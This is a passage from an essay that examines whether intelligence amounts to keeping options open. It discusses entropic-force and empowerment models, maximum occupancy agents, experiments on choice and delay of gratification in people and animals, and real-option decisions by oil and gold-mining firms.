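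The word "spontaneously" needs care because, as the science writer Philip Ball (2013) observes, nothing in physics makes these particles obey the force, and the researchers imposed it. Ball also reports their reply that natural selection might favour things that can "capture" more of the future. If so, the force would describe a tendency that evolution gave some creatures because it helped them survive. That tendency would then be a means to survival, much as Klyubin and colleagues suggest for empowerment, rather than intelligence itself.

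### Kappen's objection

The physicist Hilbert Kappen (2018) raised a more damaging problem in *Comment*, which argues that the force, calculated from its own definition, should be zero in all the published examples.

A walker on an endless street tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to go left or right. Over ten steps there are 1,024 equally likely paths, so the entropy of the walker's future is 10 bits wherever the walk begins. Because the entropy is the same at every starting point, it rises in neither direction, and the force is zero.

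Kappen proves the same for a much larger class of systems. In these systems, the state after each small step is a predictable part plus random noise. The predictable part may be as complicated as the swing of a pole, but it shifts the possible next states without spreading them out. The entropy added at each step therefore depends only on the size of the noise. If the noise is the same everywhere, the total entropy added over all steps is the same from every starting state.

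The paper states that collisions with the walls are elastic, and Kappen argues that a bounce only turns a path into its mirror image, which leaves the entropy unchanged. Walls that absorbed whatever hit them could change the entropy, since paths that ended there would contribute nothing more to it.

He allows two exceptions. His proof no longer holds if some of the moving parts are hidden from the calculation, which might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not the particle in the box or the pole. If time is continuous instead of divided into steps, the entropy becomes infinite and has to be measured relative to some reference motion. That relative entropy does vary from state to state, but Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify a reference motion.

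The objection is that the stated principle doesn't explain why the simulated pole stood up, so the behaviour may come from some detail of how the simulation works. Until someone identifies that detail, the demonstrations are weak evidence for anything as general as a theory of intelligence.

The objection doesn't apply to empowerment, which counts the different states an agent can reach rather than the paths to them. In Klyubin and colleagues' model, a pole that has fallen onto the cart stays there. All 1,024 sequences of pushes are still available, but they all leave the pole in the same place. So the designers' explanation for the balanced pole in their simulation holds.

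### Agents that use their options

An agent could also try to use as many of its options as possible, instead of just keeping them available. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) call this the *maximum occupancy principle* in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*. They propose that a major goal of intelligence is to occupy as much of the space of possible actions and states as it can. They see eating as a way for an animal to keep moving, whereas exploration is usually explained as a way to find food.

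Their agent lives in a Markov decision process and tries to maximise the average of

−Σ γᵗ × [ α × ln π(aₜ | sₜ) + β × ln p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

where γ is the discount factor, π is the probability with which the agent chooses an action and p is the probability of the state that follows. Both logarithms are large and negative for improbable events, so the agent gains by doing things it rarely does and by ending up in states that rarely follow. The weights α and β set how much each kind of variety counts. Most of their simulations set β to 0, so that only variety of action matters.

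In one test, the agent moved through four rooms with a little food in each. It lost energy at every step and died when it had none left. It roamed through all four rooms and visited every spot unless the food was very poor. But when its energy ran low, it went almost straight to the nearest food. An agent whose goal was food spent most of its time beside one source. An agent that moved at random died early.

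In another, a mouse shared a space with a cat and a single food source. The mouse learned to lure the cat around an obstacle and then reach the food while the cat was behind it. It circled clockwise and counterclockwise about equally often. A mouse rewarded for every moment it stayed alive used the same trick, but nearly always circled clockwise.

The same principle gives a different result from empowerment on the familiar cart, as a comparison of the agents' aims shows.

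| What the agent maximises | What it does with the pole |
|---|---|
| Empowerment | Holds it close to upright |
| Entropy of future paths (Wissner-Gross and Freer) | Holds it upright, for reasons Kappen disputes |
| Occupancy of actions and states | Swings it from side to side, without letting it fall |
| A reward of 1 for each step before the pole falls | Holds it close to upright |

The last row matters for the claim that keeping options open is a sign of intelligence. An agent that aims only to avoid a fall balances the pole much as one that aims only to keep its options open does, so an observer can't tell from a balanced pole which aim produced it.

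Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also describe a simple form of altruism. Their agent can open a fence that confines a pet, which wanders at random. With β at 0, the agent leaves the fence open about half the time. With β at 1, it counts the pet's movements as variety and almost always leaves the fence open. But by this formula, the agent would do the same for a rolling ball with an equally unpredictable path.

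### Why the occupancy agent avoids death

These agents stay alive without any instruction to do so. In the formula, a dead agent can only repeat one action, "stay", forever. That adds no variety, so death has a value of zero.

The strength of this preference depends on the discount factor, γ. Suppose one door leads to a room where the agent always has two actions available, and another leads to death. With α at 1 and β at 0, the best policy takes the door to death once in 513 visits if γ is 0.9, and one time in three if γ is 0.5. Taking that door is part of the best policy because the agent values variety in its choices, including this one, and a lower γ gives less weight to the variety it would lose later.

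In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, the philosopher Alex Kiefer (2025) questions giving death zero entropy. A dead body decays and its parts scatter, so a physically realistic model would give death a very high entropy. Kiefer argues that death should then attract agents that maximise occupancy. Suppose the remains move at random among four arrangements at every step after death, and β is 1, so that variety of states counts. With γ at 0.9, the best policy now chooses death 512 times in 513.

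Kiefer concludes that these agents rely on a constraint that the formula doesn't mention. Their instinct to survive comes from the fact that someone has already divided the world into an agent that acts and surroundings that don't. Someone has also decided that variety is worth having only if it is in the agent's actions or the agent has to be alive to produce it. With β at 0, as in most of the simulations, an agent's scattered remains would add nothing, but only because they no longer count as anyone's actions.

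He still regards entropy maximisation under local constraints as the core of intelligence, and sees empowerment and maximum occupancy as versions of it. This makes the identity claim much less informative. If a system's behaviour depends on both the drive and the constraints, and the constraints differ from one creature to the next, knowing that they all maximise entropy helps us little in predicting what any of them will do.

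### What the designer supplies

Klyubin and colleagues call empowerment universal because its definition is the same in every world. But its numerical value depends on several choices that someone other than the agent makes.

The list of actions is one of them, and the sensors are another. Suppose the grid world has a cupboard containing a hundred buttons, each of which plays a different tune. An agent that can hear has about 6.7 bits of empowerment in the cupboard, because it can play any tune, stay silent or step outside. In the open it has only 2.3, so it will stay in the cupboard, though most people would not call this a sign of great intelligence. If the designer removes its hearing, the cupboard gives it little more empowerment than a pit. Any count of options depends on which differences are included, a difficulty that Thorstad's Dreamland also raised for the theorems about reward.

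In the cart test, nobody told the agent to balance the pole, but its designers did give it a sensor that showed the pole's angle. An agent that could see only the cart's position would have had much less reason to hold the pole up, since it could push the cart to many different places with the pole lying flat. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that choosing which part of the sensor input counts can steer an agent towards particular aspects of the world. In their own simulations, only an agent's final location counted. If the arrangement of the blocks had counted too, the flying agent would have lost options each time it destroyed a block.

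The agent's choices also depend on how far ahead it plans. An agent that plans one step ahead won't leave an open room for a narrow corridor, where it can only go forward, go back or stay, because its empowerment would fall from 2.3 bits to 1.6. An agent that plans far enough ahead to see a large hall at the other end will go through the corridor.

The designer also decides what counts as death. In the occupancy agent's version of the cart, a run ends when the pole tilts by more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches the edge of its track. The agent swings the pole widely, but within those limits. If the designer had let the agent swing a fallen pole back up, falling would have been another option for it to try.

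Finally, Salge and colleagues gave their agent a perfect model of how its world works. A real creature would have to learn this, and much of what we ordinarily call intelligence is this kind of learning. Even with a perfect model, two agents with the same aim can differ in skill. Salge and colleagues consider a case with ten reachable states, in which 91% of action sequences lead to the same state and 1% to each of the others. An agent that tries 100 random sequences will find six or seven of the ten on average, while one that tries 1,000 will almost certainly find them all. The second agent is better at identifying its options, and since both have the same aim, that difference in ability can't be a difference in aim.

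### A program that kept options in order to win

In 1980 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard wrote a program to play Othello, a board game in which players try to end with the most discs of their own colour. The program, which he recalls in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014), judged a position by adding up several features, each multiplied by a weight. It learned the weights from experience, so a feature with no effect on winning would end up with a weight of zero.

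The program improved greatly when Hibbard added a feature, the number of moves open to the program minus the number open to its opponent. Afterwards nobody in his university department could beat it. Opponents often had only one or two legal moves, and had to make bad ones.

Hibbard gives no scores or records of games, so this is an anecdote, but Klyubin and colleagues also describe counting available moves as a powerful rule of thumb in Othello. The program is a useful example because it had a goal apart from its options. Hibbard supplied the feature, but the program's results determined its weight. In a game where having many moves didn't help, the same learning method would have given the feature a weight near zero. An agent whose only goal is empowerment has no such way to discover that options don't help.

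The feature also rewarded the program for taking options away from someone else. That is easy to explain if options are a means to winning, but it fits poorly with the idea that intelligence as such expands freedom of action, unless we add that only the agent's own freedom counts.

### Narrowing the future

Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of what intelligence does seems to be the reverse of the identity claim. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he describes an *optimisation process* as one that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". A heap of metal and rubber could end up by chance in countless arrangements, almost none of which is a working car, but engineers reliably produce one of the few that are.

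He arrived at this idea by looking for what human intelligence has in common with natural selection and with a device he imagined for a story, which forced certain outcomes without thinking about them. The idea therefore also covers systems that narrow the future without having a mind.

He also recalls what was wrong with an AI design of his own from 1997. As far as he could tell in hindsight, it would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools: "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". This is the same problem as the probe with the full tank, on a much larger scale.

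Narrowing the future and keeping it open conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can narrow what happens now while keeping many later outcomes possible. The agent with the pole keeps many future angles possible while holding the actual angle within a few degrees of upright. Because it reliably brings about this one outcome out of many, it fits Yudkowsky's description of an optimisation process, and its target is a state with many options. Other processes have other targets, such as a finished car, and some of those leave few options or none. The claim that intelligence is the same thing as keeping options open treats one possible target as the whole of intelligence.

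A definition that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 is neutral about targets. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it by

Υ(π) = Σ over μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. An agent gets a high score by doing well in many environments, whatever each one rewards. An agent that always keeps its options open will do well where that helps, as in Othello, and badly where success requires a commitment. To get a high score overall, an agent must be able to tell which kind of environment it is in. Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no general method can find K, but the definition separates the ability to reach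 goals from any particular goal.

A delivery robot illustrates how the two can work together. It is in a hallway with a parcel for one of four rooms, and each door locks permanently behind anyone who enters. Delivery to the correct room is worth 100 and to any other room nothing. At the start, the robot has no information about which room is correct. After one minute, it will learn from a message whether the room is on the left or the right, and after two minutes, it will learn from another which of the two rooms on that side is correct. Each minute of delay reduces the score by 10.

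| When the robot enters a room | Chance of the right room | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 25% | 25 |
| After the first message | 50% | 40 |
| After the second message | 100% | 80 |
| A minute later still | 100% | 70 |

The robot should keep all its options open until the second message arrives and then give them up immediately. It doesn't always need to wait until it is certain. If the second message took six minutes to arrive instead of one, waiting for it would be worth only 30, and the robot should pick one of the two remaining rooms after the first message.

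A robot that maximised its empowerment would have 2.3 bits of it in the hallway, where it can enter any of the four rooms or stay, and zero in a locked room. It would therefore stay in the hallway and never deliver the parcel. For the first two minutes, an observer couldn't tell the two robots apart, because both stand in the hallway. When the second message arrives, the robot that aims to deliver the parcel enters a room.

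## Experiments on people and animals

Psychologists have run tests on people and animals that resemble the case of the two robots in the hallway. They present an extra option that has little or no further use, make subjects give something up to keep it, and see which ones keep it anyway. Other researchers have studied whether people and animals that do well on intelligence tests are also better at passing up a small reward to get a larger one later.

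### Doors that close

Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, had 157 people play a computer game with three doors and 100 clicks. Clicking a door opened a room, and each click inside the room paid a random amount that averaged 3 cents. Moving to another room used up a click and paid nothing. For some players, the doors never changed. For the others, every click shrank the doors to the two rooms they weren't in by a fifteenth of their original width. One click on a shrinking door restored it, but a door left alone for 15 clicks vanished for good.

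All three rooms paid the same on average, although the players didn't know this, so the best plan was to enter any room and stay there. Players with permanent doors switched rooms 7.5 times on average and gave up 8% of what they could have earned. Players with shrinking doors switched 16.7 times and gave up 14%. They could have kept all three doors open throughout with about 14 switches, fewer than their average, by rotating through the rooms and spending seven clicks on each.

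The whole game was worth about $3, so the threat of losing a door cost the average player less than 20 cents. Shin and Ariely also say that this loss isn't evidence of irrationality, because players had to try the rooms to find out what each one paid. It therefore makes sense to look behind a door that is about to close.

Their second experiment, with 105 people and 50 clicks each, tested this explanation. Some players had 50 unpaid practice clicks first, and others saw a graph of the payoffs and learned that the averages were equal. Shrinking doors still led to more switching, and the extra information did not significantly change the size of the effect. The clearest waste was leaving a room, clicking once in another and coming straight back, which uses three clicks to earn one payment. Players with shrinking doors did this 0.36 times each on average, and the others 0.07 times. The difference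 is real, but an average of 0.36 also means that at least 64% of the players with shrinking doors never did it.

In a third experiment, 86 people made 100 practice clicks before the paid game, and some had to pay 3 cents for every switch. Players with shrinking doors switched 13.3 times, compared with 5.4 times for players whose doors did not shrink, and the fee did not significantly reduce that gap.

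The last experiment, with 91 people, tested why players keep doors open. In three of its five versions, a player could bring back a vanished door at any time by pressing a button, free or for a fee.

| What happens to an unused door | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| It stays | 6.1 |
| It vanishes for good | 12.8 |
| It vanishes, but the player can bring it back free | 10.4 |
| It vanishes, but the player can bring it back for 6 cents | 13.0 |
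| It vanishes, but the player can bring it back for 30 cents | 12.1 |

A player who can bring a door back for free loses nothing when it vanishes. Someone who wanted flexibility, whether as a means or for its own sake, should therefore have played as if the doors never vanished. Players instead behaved much as they did when doors vanished for good, and Shin and Ariely conclude that people mainly dislike seeing options disappear. If they are right, the best-known experiment on keeping options open is largely about that dislike rather than a desire for flexibility. But each version had fewer than 20 people on average, so the data can't rule out a smaller desire for flexibility as well.

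The effect also depends on how hard it is to tell the options apart. In *When to Walk Away*, Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) ran a version with nine options and varied how much their payoffs differed. People were more willing to abandon poor options when the differences were easier to see.

Monkeys do something similar. *Choice, control, and animal welfare* (Englund and Cronin, 2023) describes a 2018 experiment by Perdue and Brown in which capuchin monkeys chose between two icons, and the one they didn't choose shrank until it disappeared. The monkeys occasionally picked the icon they liked less, which kept it on the screen. Perdue and Brown called such behaviour irrational, but the two icons differed only in risk and provided the same amount of food overall, so the monkeys gave up very little.

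Paying attention to what is about to vanish can also be the best policy. Babb (2024) discusses tasks in which one food disappears unless the animal takes it first, while the other remains available. Capuchins learn to take the disappearing food first, which gets them both. A wild monkey may face the same choice between an insect and a piece of fruit.

### Options that improve or run out with use

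Whether a spare option is worth keeping depends on how use changes the current one. In *Foraging for Alternatives*, Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014) argue that people should keep alternatives in environments where an option gets worse with use, as a berry bush does when an animal feeds on it, and commit themselves where it gets better, as a musical instrument does for someone who practises.

An example with invented numbers illustrates their argument. Suppose a slot machine pays 60 points on the first play and 5 fewer on each play after that, but goes back to 60 when the player moves to another room. Changing rooms takes one turn. With two such rooms, the best plan is to play four times and then switch, which earns 4,200 points in 100 turns. A player who has let every other door close earns 390 points in the first 12 turns and nothing afterwards. Keeping a second room open is therefore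 worth 3,810 points over 100 turns, while a third would add nothing. If the machine instead paid 5 points more with each play and fell back to 60 when the player left, the best plan would be to pick one room and stay there.

Neth and colleagues tested 63 students with a game like Shin and Ariely's, set in three casinos. The students heard a rumour that the machines in one casino paid less the longer a player stayed in a room, that those in another paid more, and that payoffs in the third never changed. In fact, average payoffs didn't change with use in any casino. Within each casino, the three rooms paid the equivalent of 50, 55 and 60 points on average.

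In the casino that supposedly never changed, students switched rooms 5.5 times when the doors were permanent and 8.9 times when unused doors closed, replicating the original effect. The threat of closure increased switching most in the casino where machines supposedly ran down. It still increased switching where they supposedly improved, but by less.

People therefore adjust how much effort they put into keeping spare options according to what they believe about their surroundings, and they do so in the direction that makes sense in the slot machine example. This selectiveness is closer to a sign of intelligence than keeping every door open is. But the study can't show that the adjustment helped them earn more points, since only the rumours differed. In the last 25 clicks, students who faced both closing doors and a rumour of decline averaged 56.2 points per play, compared with over 58 in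 the other two casinos.

Neth and colleagues suggest that even the remaining effect in the "improving" casino may be sensible, because in real life nobody can guarantee that an option will never get worse. This is plausible, but the same argument could be used to justify almost any amount of switching. To test it, researchers would have to measure how often good options fail in everyday life and compare that risk with what people lose by keeping a reserve.

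### Choosing for the sake of choosing

In Kreps's theorem, having more options is a means to a better result. Psychologists have looked for cases in which people or animals prefer more options even though the extra ones can't improve the result. Catania reported in 1975 that pigeons preferred a key that led to a choice of keys over one that led to a single key, although both led to the same food.

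Pigeons might prefer a set of several keys because it offers more to look at, rather than more to choose from. Catania and Sagvolden tried to rule this out in 1980 by giving the pigeons four keys in two colours on either side. On one side, three green keys produced food and one red key didn't, while on the other, one green key produced food and three red ones didn't. The pigeons still preferred the side with three keys that produced food.

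Perdue, Evans and colleagues (2014), in *Do monkeys choose to choose?*, gave six capuchins and five rhesus monkeys four computer tasks to complete for food. A monkey could move a cursor to one of two icons, either to choose the order of the tasks itself or to have the computer assign a random order. Either way, it had to do all four tasks. The monkeys needed a lot of practice, but by the third pair of icons, each of the 11 chose the order itself in 67% to 99% of trials.

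This preference could still be a means to an end. A monkey that picks its own order can do the quick tasks first and get its food sooner, as Perdue and colleagues acknowledge. So they also ran trials in which the computer copied the order the monkey had last chosen. The preference was much weaker in these trials. With the third pair of icons, four of the five rhesus monkeys still preferred to choose, doing so in 55% to 64% of trials, but none of the five capuchins tested did.

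Perdue and colleagues report that no monkey preferred the assigned order, but they tested statistically only for a preference for choosing. Two capuchins, Logan and Nala, seem to have preferred the assigned order with the first pair of icons. Logan took it in 77% of 480 trials and Nala in 63%, which would almost never happen by chance, though they might have liked the look of the icon. Englund and Cronin's review describes the monkeys as preferring to choose even when the computer copied their order, which is more than these results support.

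The evidence from people is stronger. In *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023) had 58 people learn how often different pictures paid a small sum of money. In each trial, people then decided whether to choose between two pictures themselves or accept one selected by the computer. The computer's picture paid as often as the better of the other two. People opted to choose for themselves in 64% of trials.

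In one part of the experiment, the computer's picture always paid, one of the other two always paid, and the remaining one never did. People had already learned this, so they had nothing left to explore. They still chose to pick for themselves in 66% of trials, although they earned about 1% less when they did, because they sometimes picked the wrong picture. Kreps's account could explain this as a wish for flexibility only if they might suddenly want the picture that never paid.

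Munuera and colleagues then measured how much people would give up to choose for themselves. With another 36 people, they kept the better free picture's chance of payment at 75% and raised the chance for the computer's picture. On average, people were indifferent between the two when the computer's picture paid 88% of the time, or 17% more often. When it paid 95% of the time, they still chose for themselves in 39% of trials. People seem to value choosing, since their preference reversed only when the computer's picture paid sufficiently more often, though some of the trials in that 39% may have been slips or attempts to relieve boredom.

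Other experiments had similar results. In *The Lure of Choice* (2003), Bown, Read and Summers found that people were more likely to pick an option when the path to it also offered a second, less attractive one. According to Englund and Cronin, 2011 research by Leotti and Delgado found that merely expecting to make a choice activates brain circuits involved in reward.

In these experiments, however, the person picks a picture moments after being given the choice, and then no options remain. People who enjoy choosing might use up their options faster than people who don't. The experiments therefore support the view that having a choice is an end in itself for many people, but they aren't evidence that people hold back from irreversible steps.

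The experiments also don't suggest that the preference is a sign of intelligence. Researchers have found it in rats, pigeons, monkeys and people, but none of these experiments compared more intelligent individuals with less intelligent ones. Because pigeons and university students share the preference, it does little to distinguish one from the other, which makes it a weak sign of intelligence by the test described earlier.

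### Choices that people can change

Being able to reverse a decision may also make people less happy with it. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) asked photography students to keep one of their own prints and give up another. Only some students could change their minds later, and they liked the print they had kept less than the other students liked theirs.

Other students predicted that being able to swap would make no difference to how much they liked their prints. In Gilbert and Ebert's explanation, people start to see the good in what they have once a decision is final, but the chance to reverse it interferes with this. Even so, when Gilbert and Ebert let people choose between a decision they could change and one they couldn't, most wanted the one they could change.

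If people keep such options open to be more satisfied, they are mistaken about their own feelings, but satisfaction may not be all they want. A student who later realises that the other print is better can swap only if the exchange is still open, and she may reasonably care about having the better print even if she worries about the choice for a few days. The experiment shows that keeping options open has a drawback that people overlook, which a sensible person would weigh against the chance of needing those options.

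### Waiting and intelligence

Researchers have studied waiting much more than shrinking doors, and some studies do compare people's willingness to wait with their intelligence. In a typical experiment, people choose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. Psychologists use these choices to estimate how steeply each person discounts the future.

*Delay Discounting and Intelligence* (Shamosh and Gray, 2008) combined the results of 24 studies. More intelligent people discounted the future less, with an average correlation of −0.23. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one.) Differences in intelligence account for about 5% of the differences in discounting. If both traits are normally distributed, someone who is more patient than average has a 57% chance of also being more intelligent than average, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated.

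This somewhat supports the sign claim, though only for comparisons between people. It counts against the identity claim, because by the same calculation 43% of people who are *less* patient than average are more intelligent than average. If intelligence were the same thing as such restraint, there should be hardly any such people.

The correlation also has several possible causes. Intelligence may make people more patient, or patience may help them get through a long test. Income and schooling may affect both. Some people may also be better at spotting a good deal. Suppose the choice is between $50 today and $60 in a month. Anyone who can borrow at 2% a month should wait, even if she wants to spend the money today, because she can borrow $50 now, repay $51 and keep $9. Her choice to wait may reflect her understanding of interest rather than how she values the future.

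*Self-Control in Chimpanzees Relates to General Intelligence* (Beran and Hopkins, 2018) reports a similar relation in 40 chimpanzees. The chimpanzees could choose a larger reward that they had to wait for, and they were also given a set of problems about quantities, tools and social cues. General ability was most closely related to *efficiency*, which compared how often a chimpanzee chose to wait with how often it managed to. A chimpanzee that chose to wait but then gave in gained little from trying. The more able animals seem to have been better at matching their choices to what they could do, which isn't the same as always choosing to wait.

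*Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (Schnell et al., 2021) reports an experiment in which six cuttlefish could eat a piece of prawn at once or wait for a live shrimp, which they prefer. The longest they would wait ranged from 50 to 130 seconds, and those that waited longest also did better on a learning task. With only six animals, an ordinary correlation must be stronger than 0.81 to be statistically significant, so any significant correlation in such a small group will look strong. Estimating the relation's true strength would take many more cuttlefish.

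As a control, the experiment included trials in which the cuttlefish could see the shrimp but never get it, and in those trials they didn't wait. Most studies of patience lack such a control. If waiting always brings the larger reward, an animal that understands the situation and one that is merely slow to act will both appear to have self-control, so telling them apart requires a task in which waiting is sometimes a mistake.

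In the best-known test of waiting, the marshmallow test, children choose between one treat now and two if they can wait. The psychologist Walter Mischel began running it at a Stanford nursery school in the late 1960s, and later studies reported that the children who waited longer did better at school as teenagers. *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* (Watts, Duncan and Quan, 2018) examined this link in a larger and more varied group, concentrating on children whose mothers had no college degree. Each extra minute a child waited at age four went with achievement about a tenth of a standard deviation higher at 15.

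This relation was only half as strong as in the earlier studies, and it fell by about two thirds when Watts and colleagues adjusted for family background, home environment and the child's early cognitive ability. Much of the remaining relation came from the difference between children who waited at least 20 seconds and those who didn't. A 2024 follow-up by Sperber and colleagues found that waiting was only weakly related to education at age 26, with a correlation of 0.17. Nearly all such relations became insignificant after similar adjustments.

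These results weaken the idea that teaching a child to wait will improve her later life, and many people took them as a refutation of the marshmallow test. But they don't show that waiting and intelligence are unrelated. A child may wait longer and do well at school because she is bright, and adjusting for early cognitive ability removes that part of the relation between waiting and later achievement.

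### Trust, hunger and ways of life

A child who eats the marshmallow right away may have good reason to doubt that a second one is coming. In *Rational Snacking* (2013), Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin gave 28 children the marshmallow test, in which a child who waits to eat one marshmallow gets another. Before the test, an adult promised each child better art supplies, but she brought them to only half of the children and apologized to the rest. The children who got the supplies waited about 12 minutes on average for the second marshmallow, and the others waited about 3 minutes.

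Children were assigned to the reliable adult at random, so the difference can't be due to intelligence or self-control. A broken promise gives a child the same reason to hurry that the risk of fire gave the weather station's staff. Children who grow up among people who can't keep their promises may learn to eat right away. In a study that compares children from different homes, this learned behavior could easily look like a lack of ability.

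Hunger can have a similar effect. A bird that will starve within the hour gains nothing from twice as much food tomorrow. *Hungry pigeons prefer sooner rare food over later likely food* (2024) reports that pigeons on restricted food chose a shorter delay over a better chance of being fed. Researchers often keep laboratory animals hungry so that they will work for food, and the results may be a poor guide to how the same animals would choose when well fed.

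Species also differ in how much their way of life rewards waiting. Stevens, Hallinan and Hauser (2005) compared two small South American monkeys and found that marmosets waited about 14 seconds for a larger portion of food, while tamarins waited about 8. Marmosets eat tree gum, which takes time to ooze out after they bite the bark. Tamarins eat more insects, which can escape if the monkey waits. This difference in diet could explain the result without marmosets being more intelligent.

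Storing food might also favour patience, since an animal that hides a nut has to leave it uneaten. Eurasian jays store food, and in 2022 Schnell, Boeckle and Clayton reported that the jays that waited longest for a favourite food also did best on a set of cognitive tasks, though they tested only ten birds. Storing food may explain why jays as a species can wait, but it doesn't explain why some jays wait longer than others. Schnell and colleagues suggest that cuttlefish, which don't store food, may have evolved patience because they spend long periods camouflaged and motionless, and expose themselves to predators whenever they move to feed.

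Comparing many species gives a better idea of which traits go with patience. Stevens (2014), in *Evolutionary pressures on primate intertemporal choice*, compared waiting times across 13 primate species, accounting for how closely they are related. A combined measure of body weight, brain size, lifespan and territory size predicted how long a species would wait, but brain size relative to body size did not. Large primates have large brains, but they also live longer and can go longer without a meal, so any of these traits could explain why they wait. For example, a long-lived animal is more likely to survive to collect a delayed reward, regardless of its intelligence.

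## Records of firms that own finite resources

Most subjects in these experiments had only a few cents, a snack or a few minutes at stake. A company that owns an oilfield or a gold mine makes irreversible choices that cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and its goal, profit, is clearer than an animal's. Economists have used public records of when such companies drilled wells and closed or reopened mines to check whether they wait as long as they should under option theory.

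### Drilling when prices are hard to predict

The Dixit-Pindyck threshold rises with volatility, so oil firms should drill fewer wells when they expect wider swings in the oil price, even if they expect the same average price. Kellogg (2014) tested this in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* with records of oil drilling in Texas from 1993 to 2003.

There is no record of how volatile a firm expected prices to be, so Kellogg inferred it from financial options, which let their holders buy or sell oil contracts at a fixed price. An option is worth more when traders expect larger price swings, and a standard formula converts its price into the volatility they expect. Kellogg wanted the expected volatility of oil for delivery in 18 months, but options that far ahead traded on only 18 days a year on average, so he used options with two to six months left. From these he derived the volatility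 of one-month contracts, then scaled it by the usual ratio of 18-month to one-month volatility. Over the whole period, his estimates of one-month volatility averaged 30.8%, and actual volatility averaged 31.1%.

In his model, a firm drills a well if the oil it expects per dollar of drilling cost is above a trigger. The trigger depends on the oil price, the cost of renting a rig and the expected volatility. One parameter measures how strongly firms respond to changes in volatility. It is 1 if their response is optimal in theory and 0 if they ignore the changes.

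Kellogg found that the size of firms' response to changes in volatility was consistent with the optimum, and that a firm would lose a significant amount of money by ignoring those changes. He also found that expectations taken from option prices explained drilling better than measures based on past price swings, which suggests that the firms were looking ahead.

The estimate is less exact than "consistent with the optimum" may suggest, because it depends on how firms expected the oil price to drift, which Kellogg had to estimate separately. Allowing for errors in that separate estimate roughly triples the margin of error in the versions of his model where the parameter comes out near 1. The result also describes the average response across 1,150 wells, so some firms may have responded too much and others hardly at all.

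Later evidence points in the same direction. Dossani and Elder (2024), in *Uncertainty and investment*, studied weekly counts of American oil rigs since 2012, when horizontal drilling and fracking were already widespread. They found that uncertainty about the oil price significantly reduced drilling.

In copper mining, however, uncertainty has led the owners of many mines to invest sooner and at lower copper prices. One possible reason is that a large mine takes years to build. A firm that waits for a high price may have no copper to sell until the price has fallen again, and a firm that starts early can still stop if the price collapses.

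### Output from existing wells

Hotelling's rule suggests that oil producers should pump less when they expect prices to rise quickly. In *Hotelling under Pressure*, Anderson, Kellogg and Salant (2018) found that output from existing wells in Texas did not respond to the oil price, but drilling did. Between 1990 and 2008, a 10% higher price was associated with about 6% more drilling.

Their explanation is that reservoir pressure limits how fast oil can flow and falls as the oil comes out. Suppose a well can produce at most 10% of its remaining oil each year. If the owner holds back a barrel this year, she can produce only an extra tenth of a barrel next year, 0.09 of a barrel the year after, and so on. At 5% interest and a constant price, the delay costs her a third of the barrel's value. She gains by holding it back only if the price rises by more than 50% by next year and then stays there.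 If she could pump as fast as she liked, and pumping cost nothing, a rise of just over 5% would be enough.

The weather station's staff could burn any amount of diesel in any year, but an oil well limits how fast its owner can extract the oil. She does best to produce at the maximum rate at almost any price that covers the running costs, so she makes her real decision about depletion earlier, when she chooses whether to drill.

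Anderson and colleagues therefore apply a modified version of Hotelling's rule to drilling. It replaces the profit on a tonne with the revenue a firm can expect from a new well minus the cost of drilling it. If this gain will grow faster than the interest rate, the firm should wait to drill. Drilling also costs more when many firms want to drill, which discourages them from drilling all their wells at once. The model can explain why a region's output rises to a peak and then declines. Output grows while new wells add more oil than old ones lose, and falls once drilling slows.

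Well owners appear to consider future prices when they still have a choice to make, but someone who watched only their existing wells might conclude that they never do. Any test of whether an agent conserves a resource therefore has to look at decisions where holding back would save something for later.

### Closing and reopening gold mines

A firm with a gold mine can close it when the gold price falls and reopen it when the price recovers, but both steps cost money. According to option theory, the firm should therefore use different trigger prices for closing and reopening. For example, it might close the mine when gold falls below $300 an ounce but reopen it only when gold rises above $400. At $350, it should leave the mine as it is, whether open or closed. Economists call this dependence on the past *hysteresis*.

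Volatility should widen the gap between the two prices. Suppose a mine will lose $2 million this year, and next year, its last, is equally likely to earn $10 million or lose $14 million. Closing is free, but reopening costs $6 million. If the firm keeps the mine open this year and closes it next year only if it would lose money, it can expect −2 + ½ × 10 = $3 million. If it closes the mine now, it can expect ½ × (10 − 6) = $2 million, so it should accept this year's loss. Now suppose the mine will instead either earn $2 million or lose $6 million next year. The average for that year is the same, but keeping the mine open this year would lose $1 million on average, so the firm should close it at once.

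In *When are real options exercised?*, Moel and Tufano (1999) collected records of 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. Of these, 213 closed at least once. Firms said they closed 86 mines because of the gold price and 79 because reserves were exhausted, and gave no reason for 44. Only 26 mines reopened. As gold fell from about $470 an ounce in 1988 to $330 in 1993, the share of usable mines that had closed for economic reasons rose from 4% to 16%. The price then recovered until late 1995, but few mines reopened.

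The table gives their estimates of how likely a mine was to be open in a given year. "Higher" means one standard deviation above the average, except for the gold price.

| | Open the year before | Closed the year before |
|---|---|---|
| Average mine | 91.5% | 16.0% |
| Gold price $10 higher | 92.8% | 18.3% |
| Higher cost of producing each ounce | 84.1% | 8.5% |
| Higher fixed costs | 97.5% | 34.0% |
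| Higher volatility of the gold price | 94.0% | no significant effect |

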